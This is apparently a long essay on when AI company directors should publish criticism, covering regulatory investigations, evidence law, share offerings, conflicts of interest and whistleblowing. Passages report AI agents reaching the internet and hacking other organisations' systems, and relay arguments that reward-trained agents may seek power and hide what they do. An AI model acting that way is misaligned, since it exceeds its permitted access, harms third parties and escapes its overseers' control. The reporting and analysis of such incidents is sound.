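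The drawbacks of giving the board brief notice look small. A week's delay would have harmed nobody, and the paper would have been hard to suppress because it had two other authors and the backing of a university research centre. The benefit would also have been modest, perhaps a corrected guess and some better phrasing. Toner reportedly told the board afterwards that she wished she had phrased things better, and a colleague's reaction to the draft might have prompted her to do so before publication. The test therefore favours telling the whole board a week or two ahead and inviting comments on the facts, without promising to accept them. It is not known whether she did anything like this.

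Telling the board before publication might not have kept Toner on it. If Altman was looking for a pretext to remove her, he would have used the paper anyway or found another. But a message to all the directors would probably have drawn written replies, including one from McCauley, so nobody would have had to rely on Altman for McCauley's view of the paper.

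## Publishing while regulators are investigating

Altman thought Toner's paper was especially dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Whether he was right depends on what the FTC wanted to know and how lawyers can use a director's published opinion.

### The FTC's 2023 demand

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. When it suspects a violation, it can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and isn't an accusation. The company has to answer written questions and hand over documents, and if it refuses, the FTC can ask a court to order it to comply.

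The FTC normally keeps these investigations secret, but The Washington Post published a redacted copy of the FTC's demand to OpenAI on 13 July 2023. News reports then emphasized different parts of the investigation. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) focused on the scraping of public data and the publication of false information, while Engadget's *FTC opens investigation into ChatGPT creator OpenAI* focused on a bug that had exposed users' chat histories and payment details.

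In its demand, the FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", as quoted in Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). This part of the investigation covered the training data and the March 2023 leak. The FTC also wanted to know whether OpenAI had misled consumers or treated them unfairly in ways that could harm them, for example by damaging their reputations. That included false statements about people.

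The FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, covering a period back to June 2020, according to Search Engine Journal. Several questions were about safety, including how OpenAI checked products before launch and how it oversaw the people who reviewed its models' answers. According to *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the FTC also wanted OpenAI's advertisements, details of "prompt injection" attacks that got around its filters, and complaints about the kinds of risk described in the GPT-4 system card.

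Some politicians thought the FTC had gone too far. In a letter to the FTC's chair, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator argued that Congress had never authorised the agency to pursue harms caused by speech, such as disinformation. The senator also complained that the FTC was making OpenAI "snitch" on users who had found ways around ChatGPT's rules.

The FTC does not appear to have announced whether its investigation of OpenAI has ended, or how. This may mean little, because many FTC investigations end without action and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. MuckRock's *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* shows that someone has requested the investigation file, including any final reports, under public records law.

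### How investigators could use a director's paper

Suppose the computer scientist publishes her chapter on rushed testing while the FTC is investigating whether her company misled customers about the safety of its models.

The investigators might treat the chapter as a lead. If they didn't know that the outside testers had only six days, they could now ask the company for the access logs. But the chapter uses public facts, so it has probably saved them only a few hours of searching.

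They might also call her as a witness. The FTC can require anyone with relevant information to testify under oath, and a director who has written about testing is an obvious choice. The questions wouldn't be limited to her public sources, so she might have to describe what management told the board about the six days, although the company could object to questions about legal advice. This is a drawback for the company, because a paper that leaves out everything confidential could still lead to testimony about confidential information. But the FTC can also call directors who have published nothing, and it would probably want to hear from the chair of a safety committee anyway.

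The chapter could also help prove what the board knew. Suppose it came out in September, and the company went on telling customers until November that independent experts had tested the model thoroughly. A lawyer could use the chapter to show that at least one director doubted this by September, even if the chapter was wrong about the testing. The FTC can show that a company's misleading claims broke Section 5 without proving that the company knew they were misleading. But knowledge can matter a great deal when the FTC seeks penalties or refunds for customers.

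Finally, a lawyer might try to present the chapter as the company's own statement. A company's lawyers are likely to worry about this most, but the law on it is fairly favourable to directors who publish.

### When a director's words count as the company's

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers as proof of what it says. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a lawyer use an opponent's own statements in this way. For a company, these include statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by others that it adopted as its own. They also include statements its agents and employees made about matters within the scope of their role while they still held it.

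An independent director isn't an employee and usually isn't an agent. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, but the board controls the company, and a single director has no power to act for the company alone. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, therefore doesn't treat directors as agents merely because they are directors. So a director's academic paper shouldn't normally count as an admission by her company.

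But a director can become an agent if the board gives her a job to do, such as leading a review of the company's testing. A court might see the chair of a safety committee the same way. The FTC's lawyer would then have to show that the paper was about a matter within that job, but wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company had authorised her to write it.

If a court did admit the paper, even its guesses could be used against the company, because courts generally don't require first-hand knowledge for this kind of admission. A lawyer could quote the guess in Toner's paper about OpenAI's safety testing of ChatGPT as OpenAI's own statement, though OpenAI could bring evidence that the guess was wrong.

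Requiring approval makes it easier for the FTC to attribute the paper to the company. If the general counsel strikes out two paragraphs and clears the rest, the FTC can argue that the company authorised or adopted what remains. That argument is much weaker if the director only gave notice, or invited comments that she was free to reject. She can weaken it further by stating in the paper that the views are hers and that the company didn't approve them.

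This matters mainly in federal court. FTC staff can consider any material during an investigation, and the agency's in-house judges can admit hearsay if it is relevant and reliable enough.

### What an investigation changes

No general rule of American law stops a director from publishing truthful criticism because a regulator is investigating her company. On the day the FTC's demand leaked, Altman himself wrote in a public post that he was disappointed by the leak, that "we are confident we follow the law", and that OpenAI would work with the agency. A lawyer could attribute that post to OpenAI far more easily than anything in Toner's paper.

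Once a company expects an investigation, it has to preserve relevant documents, and its lawyers usually send a notice listing what people must keep. For a director who is also a researcher, this could include old drafts, emails to co-authors and text messages to other directors, even if they are on her university account or her own phone. She should turn off automatic deletion. Destroying, altering or hiding records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. She can agree or refuse if the chair asks her to postpone the chapter, but if he asks her to delete it, she should keep it and call a lawyer.

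She also has to be more careful with legal advice, because the board receives much more of it during an investigation. The company's lawyers may interview staff about a failed test and tell the directors what the staff said. A single director usually can't waive the company's legal privilege, but if she publishes some of the advice, the company may have to fight in court to keep the rest secret.

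Mistakes also become more serious. If the director writes that the testers had four days and later testifies that they had six, a lawyer will use the article to challenge her testimony. She should be just as careful with praise, because misleading praise could do more damage than criticism in a consumer protection case. The FTC was interested in what OpenAI had told customers about its models, and a director who calls her company's testing the most thorough in the industry may add a misleading claim to the ones the agency is already examining.

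The director should tell the company's lawyers when her paper will appear, even if she would otherwise have given very short notice. They may be about to send the FTC an answer that contradicts the paper, and either the answer or the paper may need correcting. But the lawyers represent the company, and may well prefer that she publish nothing. If she expects to testify, she should have her own lawyer.

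### Would private criticism have been safer for OpenAI?

The FTC sent its demand to OpenAI at least three months before Toner's paper came out. The agency had already asked about safety checks before launch, attacks on the models' filters and the treatment of false answers. It had also used the GPT-4 system card, which the paper discussed, as a guide to the risks. The paper's other complaints about ChatGPT had appeared in the press, so the paper gave investigators almost no new leads. Its guess about ChatGPT's testing came closest to addressing one of the FTC's questions, but the agency had already asked OpenAI for the answer.

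The FTC would also have struggled to treat the paper as OpenAI's own statement. It had addressed the demand to OpenAI, LLC, the company that made ChatGPT, while Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled that company. An FTC lawyer would have had to explain why a director of the nonprofit was speaking for the company.

Her criticism could still have carried weight with the FTC. Staff who read that an OpenAI director preferred Anthropic's approach might have felt more confident that they had found a real problem, or demanded more in a settlement. This is plausible, and Altman wasn't foolish to worry about it, but it is impossible to measure and there is no sign that it happened.

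If Toner had instead sent the same criticism to the board in a memo, OpenAI might have had to give it to the FTC, whose demands usually cover documents that a company creates up to the day it finishes complying. The memo could easily have been more damaging to OpenAI as evidence than the paper, because she would have had no reason to leave out what she knew from inside the company when writing privately to colleagues. It would also have shown that every director who read it knew of her concern from then on, while the paper is good evidence only of what its authors thought.

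Addressing the memo to the general counsel wouldn't necessarily have helped, because privilege protects a request for legal advice but not a safety complaint copied to a lawyer, and it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If she had spoken to the board instead, the FTC could have asked the people in the room what she said. Altman's email about the paper and the investigation was also an internal document, and it would probably have interested an FTC lawyer more than the paper.

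Private criticism would still have spared OpenAI some bad press. The FTC has to keep most of what it collects confidential, so customers and competitors might never have seen a memo unless the case went to court or someone leaked it. If Altman was worried about the company's reputation, he had reason to prefer a memo. But a memo would probably have been worse than the paper as a way of keeping evidence from the FTC.

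Directors still have good reason to write memos. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw, the board needs a clear account of it, and a company that repairs the flaw promptly will benefit from a record that it did.

### The investigations of 2026

A director who waits for the regulators to finish could wait a very long time. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed it was investigating both companies and others. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their AI agents had reached the internet and hacked other organisations' systems. This appears to be a new case rather than a continuation of the one from 2023, since Capelouto and Gold (2026) wrote in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC had launched it earlier in the year.

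The FTC's demands for documents followed in October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to her source, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make top executives testify. It sent Anthropic demands for testimony on 26 October, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

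The inclusion of METR and other outside groups matters to a director's co-authors. If a co-author works at a research organisation that tests the company's models, that organisation could receive its own demand, and she would have to keep her drafts as well.

A coalition of state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that the company was cooperating. New York and California lead the coalition, and New York's subpoena asks for OpenAI's internal policies on its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. California's attorney general also negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, so a Foundation director may deal with an office that is both supervisor and investigator.

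The European Commission may be the next regulator to investigate. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for more detail about the hacks and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies.

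The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts research, so it may not cover these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt this because the hacks happened during tests.

If a director publishes an article arguing that companies should assess the risks of their internal tests, she gives the European Commission an argument but no new facts about her company. A private memo could be more awkward for the company. In competition cases, EU law protects advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own staff lawyers, and courts haven't yet settled whether the same applies under the AI Act. If it does, the Commission could inspect a memo to the general counsel even if it is privileged in the United States.

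No one has announced an end to the 2023 case, and newer cases have followed. An OpenAI director who refused to publish during an investigation might have published nothing since July 2023.

### Selling shares

Share offerings restrict what companies can say more directly than investigations do. OpenAI filed confidentially for a US listing on 8 June 2026 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026)) and doesn't appear to have filed publicly yet. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October (Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026)). Its shares were priced at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, and began trading on 19 November (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

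A company generally can't offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). From then until the SEC declares the statement effective, written offers usually have to take the form of an official prospectus. The law defines an offer broadly, and publicity that builds interest in the shares can count as one. Companies therefore say very little, often until 25 days after the listing, which for Anthropic means mid-December. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft registration statement in June, it gave no price or number of shares, stated that the notice was not an offer and cited the SEC rule that allowed the notice.

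These restrictions are mainly meant to prevent hype. A chapter that calls a company's testing inadequate is unlikely to attract investors, but a passage that calls it better than its rivals' might. The company's lawyers will probably ask the director to hold back both. Delaying a policy paper by three weeks does little harm, but OpenAI has had a draft with the SEC since June and has no public date for its listing, so the director should agree to a delay only if it has an end date.

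Once a company is listed, Regulation FD requires it to give the public any important unpublished information it gives to investors or brokers. The regulation counts any director as a senior official, so an independent director's disclosures can count as Anthropic's, even though she probably doesn't speak for Anthropic under the rules of evidence. The exception is information she reveals in breach of her duty of confidence, but then she is to blame instead of the company.

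An article based on public facts doesn't cause this problem, but talking about the article might. If the computer scientist presents her chapter at a bank's conference and a fund manager asks whether the new model's tests went any better, she should decline to answer.

She should also avoid trading the shares before the article appears. If a director's criticism lowered the share price of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, investors would lose $15 billion on paper. The publication date alone could therefore be inside information for her and her co-authors.

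### The prospectus

A director should nearly always go to the board first if her criticism casts doubt on the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, if that statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out something important that was required, investors can sue everyone who was a director when the company filed it, even those who had no part in writing it. An independent director's main defence is that she made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the document was true.

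Suppose the prospectus claims that independent experts test every model thoroughly before release. The computer scientist signs it in May and publishes her chapter in June, arguing that six days is far too short. An investor's lawyer will compare the two documents and ask which one she believed. Not publishing the chapter wouldn't solve the problem, because the lawyer could ask for her drafts.

She should ask the board to correct the sentence before the company files. The board can easily agree, since the other directors could be sued over the same sentence and the company's lawyers want the document to be accurate. If the board refuses, she shouldn't sign. The law gives her a defence if she resigns before the registration statement takes effect and tells both the company and the SEC in writing that she isn't responsible for it. Her resignation could delay the offering. She would be asking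 only for a true prospectus, not trying to cut off the company's money to win a boardroom fight, though it might look like the pressure Simon Michael put on his company.

The researchers Kolter and Christiano are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, but OpenAI Group would presumably sell the shares. Section 11 therefore probably wouldn't apply to them as directors, though investors might try to sue the Foundation for controlling the company. Both researchers attend the Group's board meetings as observers, so they might still notice a false claim about safety in a draft. If they pointed it out, the Group's directors would have to take the warning seriously, because those directors would later struggle to persuade a court that they had good grounds to believe the claim.

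## Researchers on AI company boards today and their conflicts of interest

OpenAI's two researcher-directors have handled public criticism in nearly opposite ways, so a new one would have no settled custom to follow. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and says little in public about its work. Paul Christiano joined the same committee in September 2026, and by mid-November he had given a public lecture and a long interview about how badly AI could go wrong.

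### Zico Kolter and the safety committee

Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. As OpenAI noted when it appointed him, his research includes automated tests of how robust AI models are. That work is close to what the committee has to judge.

The committee began with a conflict of interest because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of its four members and so was helping to oversee his own safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) formed the committee in May 2024, and Altman was still a member when Kolter joined in August. OpenAI then made the committee independent, with Kolter as chair, and OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* does not list Altman as a member. Besides Kolter, the members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee until Christiano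 joined.

Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human survival. That would include a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

His testimony at the Musk trial is still the best public evidence of what the committee does. Besides the two formal requests to delay a model, he described many occasions when the committee asked for more information before its final review, which held up the release. Not For Private Gain quotes this part of the testimony, which suggests that counting only the two formal requests understates the committee's influence. Asking for data is a mild way to object because nobody has to call the model unsafe, but it leaves outsiders with even less to check.

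The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the attack, and the company took a week to realise its own models were responsible. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A week later, Kolter had still not commented publicly on the security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a reporter who asked for his view, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

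Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The letter described the committee as a body that makes recommendations, which was its job in 2024, but it can now also halt a release. If the senator's staff are relying on the 2024 description, the committee has not explained its current powers very well.

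Kolter may have had good reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI had said that the committee would oversee the investigation, and a chair who comments partway through looks as if he has already made up his mind. He probably also knew things about the incident that he had no right to disclose. These reasons justify waiting until an investigation ends, but not never telling the public what the committee knew and when it knew it.

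Kolter may also be short of help. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, and the committee's members are all part-time. He has to fit the work around running a university department.

### Paul Christiano's warnings

Christiano gave two main reasons for his worry in the September statement that put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over one year and 15% over three. The first was that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress very suddenly. The second was that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wanted developers to slow down when necessary and to share their evidence about the risks.

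Paul Christiano became blunter after he joined the board. On 10 November he gave the opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto, where he discussed the Hugging Face hack and told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Six days later, Patel asked him on his podcast how likely an AI takeover was within a year, and Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

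The 4% figure from September was a considered estimate, while the figure of about 10% from November was a rough answer in conversation, so the increase may overstate how much his view changed. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, also quotes him as giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI stops people from living normally within a year. That figure should be higher than the other two because it includes collateral damage as well as a takeover.

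Christiano cited public evidence for his growing alarm, pointing to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano's remarks on security are harder to separate from his board seat. He told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, and that the necessary repairs would take months and possibly a year. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Patel brought up researchers who had reached OpenAI's internal code, so that incident was public. But Christiano's claim about how much an intruder could have taken is a judgement, and he sits on the committee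 that oversees OpenAI's security, so a listener can't tell whether he worked it out from news reports or heard it in a briefing.

He did not disclose the board's deliberations. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't say who supported it.

### What his openness shows about current norms

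In 2023 Altman tried to remove Toner from OpenAI's board over a few mildly critical pages. In 2026 OpenAI's Foundation appointed a director who said on his first day that the company wasn't on track, and he was still a director two months later when he called for the company to stop part of its core work. So an OpenAI director can now say alarming things in public and stay on the board, at least for a while.

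The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because Christiano's case was easier. The Foundation knew his views and publicly gave them as a reason to appoint him. He also tends to criticise the companies together. He mentioned Anthropic's intruders along with OpenAI's, whereas Toner wrote that Anthropic had behaved better than OpenAI, which made her paper useful to a competitor. Nobody has yet seen how OpenAI would treat a director who published a finding about its testing that made a rival look better.

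We also don't know what Christiano would have written without the board seat. LessWrong carried his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, and some of the comments below it discuss his tone. He had apparently told readers that he was writing more softly because he was a director. One commenter thought this was important context for working out what he would otherwise have said. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that the danger had sharpened his tone more than the seat had softened it.

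A harsher critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. Christiano criticised OpenAI by name over its security in the November interview, which is evidence against that claim. The interview doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that directors say what they think about the industry but go easy on their own colleagues.

Other commenters defended a division of labour in which some researchers join powerful institutions and give up much of their public voice, while others stay outside and speak freely. This works only if the researchers outside are as good as those who joined. One commenter looked for an independent researcher who wrote as much as Christiano about the same problems, and didn't find one.

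Wilkins raised the opposite objection, that someone who believes AI may kill everyone shouldn't be on an AI company's board. Christiano had already answered this in September, when he wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Resigning would make his position look more consistent, but it would also remove one of the two AI researchers on the committee that can stop a release.

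Christiano's rule about externally verifiable behaviour is a good one to apply to the committee, which has so far given outsiders very little to verify. Readers who follow the rule should also give almost no weight to his statement that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues.

### Gray Swan, a government post and other ties

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons that include OpenAI's models. The seriousness of this conflict depends on his current ties to Gray Swan. If he owns shares, he gains when its tests become well known. A paid role would be a more serious conflict. If he has neither, the conflict is limited to his association with the company.

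If Gray Swan ranks an OpenAI model as the safest of ten, competitors will point out that Gray Swan's co-founder, Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, even if he never saw the test. If the model comes last, OpenAI's executives may feel about Kolter as Altman felt about Toner. A rival that gives Gray Swan early access to an unreleased model would also want to be sure that Kolter doesn't see the results. And if OpenAI buys tests from Gray Swan, the committee could end up relying on a supplier in which its chair has a financial interest.

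The independence test in OpenAI's agreement with California doesn't settle these questions, because it covers the board of OpenAI Group, where Kolter has no vote. Disclosure would help more if people see it. Someone reading a table of test results won't see a line in Kolter's university biography, so Gray Swan should put the information beside the table: his board seat, any shares or role he has in the company, and whether he was involved in the test.

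Christiano also has an unusual second role, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed this when it appointed him, and said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations matters as much as the first, because an OpenAI director who evaluated Anthropic's models for the government would be judging his company's main competitor.

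He has fewer financial ties. Commenters on LessWrong asked whether he still held OpenAI shares from his time as an employee, and he said he had none. He also confirmed that when he left in 2021 he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never said so publicly. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from that promise, but readers of his work had gone several years without knowing about it and found out only because someone asked.

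Patel introduced him as the head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. The OpenAI Foundation makes grants, and if it ever considers a grant to the center, he should leave the room during that discussion.

### Disclosure, recusal and co-authors

A researcher can disclose her board seat in a paper with one sentence, which should be specific. "The author advises several AI companies" conceals the fact that she is legally bound to serve one of them. Even with a good disclosure, readers can't tell which way to adjust, because she might go easy on her company out of loyalty or be hard on it to prove her independence. They also can't recover anything she left out.

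She should also tell the board about her outside ties and the research she has planned. Her colleagues can then keep her out of decisions in which she has a stake and warn her if the company is about to do business with her co-author's employer. This doesn't help her readers, who never see what she told the board. The board isn't a neutral judge of her conflicts either, because it will notice a tie to a competitor much faster than one that leads her to criticize the company less in her paper.

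Recusal means staying out of a board decision because of a conflict of interest. It works well when the decision is narrow. If the SSC were choosing a firm to test the next model and Gray Swan had made a bid, Kolter could leave the meeting and let the others choose. But if Gray Swan had already tested the model and the SSC were deciding whether to release it, his recusal would leave the committee without its chair and half of its AI expertise when it needed them most. It might be better to have someone else check Gray Swan's results and let him vote.

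Recusal is also hard to apply to broad questions. Christiano's recusal in government covers matters related to OpenAI. If his colleagues there drafted a standard for how long developers should test their models, it would affect OpenAI and all its competitors, and it isn't obvious whether he would have to stay out. TechCrunch's reporter doubted that the recusal would calm people who worry about the AI industry's influence on policy. A director who recuses herself from a vote may also have already read the papers for it, and those may affect what she writes next.

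Finally, she can leave comparisons between companies to her co-authors. A director's conflict of interest is strongest here, because criticizing a competitor helps her company just as praising her company does. The paper can explain that she took no part in the ranking. That makes it less likely that loyalty shaped the ranking, though a co-author who hopes to work with her again may still go easy on her company. The explanation won't do much to change headlines. Toner had two co-authors, but reporters wrote about her, the OpenAI director. The computer scientist would do better to take her name off the comparison and let her colleagues publish it separately.

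### Evidence from medicine

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers write differently once they join a company's board. The closest available evidence comes from medicine, which has decades of experience with industry money.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, collected 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results for the product 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At the second ratio, if 60% of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80% of the company-funded ones would.

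Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The company-funded studies did about as well on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). Companies may partly be choosing to fund studies of products they already expect to work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed less often with the studies' own results (a ratio of 0.83). This finding is especially worrying for a director, because she could get all her numbers right and still write a conclusion that is more favorable than they justify.

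Anderson, Dave and colleagues (2014) studied the boards of the 50 largest drug companies in *Academic Medical Center Leadership on Pharmaceutical Company Boards of Directors*, a short study in the medical journal JAMA. Of the 47 companies with usable information, 19 (40%) had at least one director who was also a leader at an academic medical centre, such as a dean or a hospital executive. The companies paid these directors an average of about $313,000 for 2012.

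Neither study measures what directors write. Lundh and colleagues sorted studies by who paid for them, but a director's critical paper usually has no company sponsor. Anderson and colleagues counted board seats and pay but didn't examine publications. A director's legal duty to the company could also bias her more than a grant would, or less if she feels secure enough in her university job to risk offending people.

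The JAMA study does point to a problem that directors can't solve by disclosing conflicts in their own papers. A dean influences other people's research through hiring, promotion and budgets. Kolter runs a department, and a junior professor there who finds something embarrassing about OpenAI may hesitate to publish it, even if Kolter would be delighted.

Anthropic has a similar overlap in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In June 2025 it appointed Richard Fontaine as a trustee. He is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose researchers write about AI and national security. Trustees choose directors but don't serve as directors, so the conflict is milder than Kolter's. But an analyst at the center who wants to criticise Anthropic still has to consider that her boss is a trustee. The center can help by disclosing the tie in every report that discusses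 Anthropic, including those Fontaine didn't work on, and by having someone other than Fontaine approve them.

### Three missing findings

A director's seat may have its largest effect on papers that are never written, which none of these remedies address. Suppose the computer scientist has made ten findings about her company's safety work, six favourable and four critical. If she publishes them all, 60% of the findings readers see are favourable. If she raises three of the critical ones only in private, readers see six favourable findings and one critical one, and the favourable share rises to 86%.

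Readers end up with a much more favorable picture of the company than she has, even though she may have done nothing wrong in any single case. Every published finding could be accurate and fully disclose her board seat, and she may have had a sensible reason to take each of the other three to the board instead of publishing it.

How badly this misleads readers depends on whether the company fixed the three problems, which the seven published findings don't show. If it fixed all three, nine of the ten things she looked at are now in order, and readers who believe 86% are close to the truth about the present. But they are wrong about how often the company makes mistakes before a director complains, which is what they would want to know about its next model. If the company fixed nothing, the true figure is still 60%.

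If a director publishes all her favourable findings but only a quarter of her critical ones, a reader who knows those rates can infer four critical findings from each one published, and estimate the true balance of favourable and critical findings. The director could therefore publish a yearly count of her private criticisms, saying for example that she raised three with the board and the company has dealt with two. This reveals no technical details, but the board may consider even the number confidential, so she should get its agreement before she joins. The public has a similar count from Kolter, who made two formal requests for delay, only because he had to testify.

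She could also publish the three findings after the company has fixed the problems, which would bring the record back to 60% after a few months. Or she could publish nothing about her own company, good or bad. That would remove the bias, but readers would lose all ten findings, including any that only she could make.

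## When private criticism fails

Suppose the computer scientist warns her board that the company is about to release another model before its outside testers have finished, and nothing changes. She can still publish a chapter based on public facts after short notice, without having to try everything else first. But the chapter may not stop the launch, and her best evidence may be confidential. If she wants to change the board's mind, she has several stronger options than emailing again.

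### Pressing the board

She should start with a written memo to every director that asks for something specific, such as postponing the launch until the testers deliver their results. If she only expresses concern, everyone can agree with her and do nothing. The memo also makes it hard for her colleagues to claim later that they didn't know, which matters because directors who ignore a red flag may breach their duty of loyalty. The main drawback is that the company may have to give the memo to a regulator. Her colleagues may also become more guarded with her if they think she is collecting evidence against them.

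If the board votes to go ahead, she can vote against and ask for the minutes to record her dissent and her reasons. In a few situations, such as an illegal dividend, Delaware law lets a director escape liability by having her dissent entered in the minutes. Otherwise a recorded dissent is only good evidence. Stockholders who inspect a company's records usually ask for the minutes first, and in the Blue Bell case, minutes that didn't mention listeria helped the plaintiff. She should read the draft minutes before she approves them, because whoever writes them may reduce her objection to "a discussion followed".

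She can't stop the launch by dissenting, but she may be able to delay it. Delaware boards can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. If management circulates a consent form for the launch, she can force a meeting by refusing to sign, which gives her another chance to persuade the other directors.

She can also propose that the board hire an outside expert with no ties to management. Her colleagues can accept this without admitting that they were wrong, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care. The review will take money and time, and its result may depend on who writes the question. If management asks a friendly consultant whether the testing "meets industry practice", the answer will probably be yes, because the whole industry is in a hurry. Her colleagues could then quote an expert against her, which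 would leave her worse off. She should ask to see the expert's instructions before the review starts.

A director's strongest internal option is to use committee powers, if she has them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and it has twice asked for a delay. But a committee normally decides by majority, so two researchers can't halt a release if three other members disagree. Stopping a launch is also expensive, and if the problem turns out to be minor, management will take the next warning less seriously.

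None of this has to take long. If the launch is on Thursday, she can send the memo, ask for an expert and call for a committee meeting on Monday.

### When going outside is justified

The best-known conditions for justified whistleblowing come from the philosopher Richard De George. He developed them in the early 1980s while writing about the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he argued that an employee may go public when three conditions hold:

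1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

De George thought the employee had a duty to go public if two further conditions held:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
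5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

De George's engineer has little left to try inside the company after writing to the board. A director already sits on the board and has no superior, but she can vote, demand an expert and talk to her colleagues one at a time. Speaking up at one meeting therefore doesn't exhaust her internal channels, though on a literal reading it could. She hasn't exhausted them until she has used those powers or has good reason to think that using them would be hopeless or too slow.

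The demand for evidence also works differently for a director. An engineer may have trouble getting documents, while a director has plenty but can't show them to the public because of her duty of confidentiality. Some dangers are also hard to prove with documents. The testers' access logs could convince an impartial observer that testing was too short, but experts who have read the same research disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. De George's conditions would therefore rarely oblige anyone to speak about that risk, however large it is.

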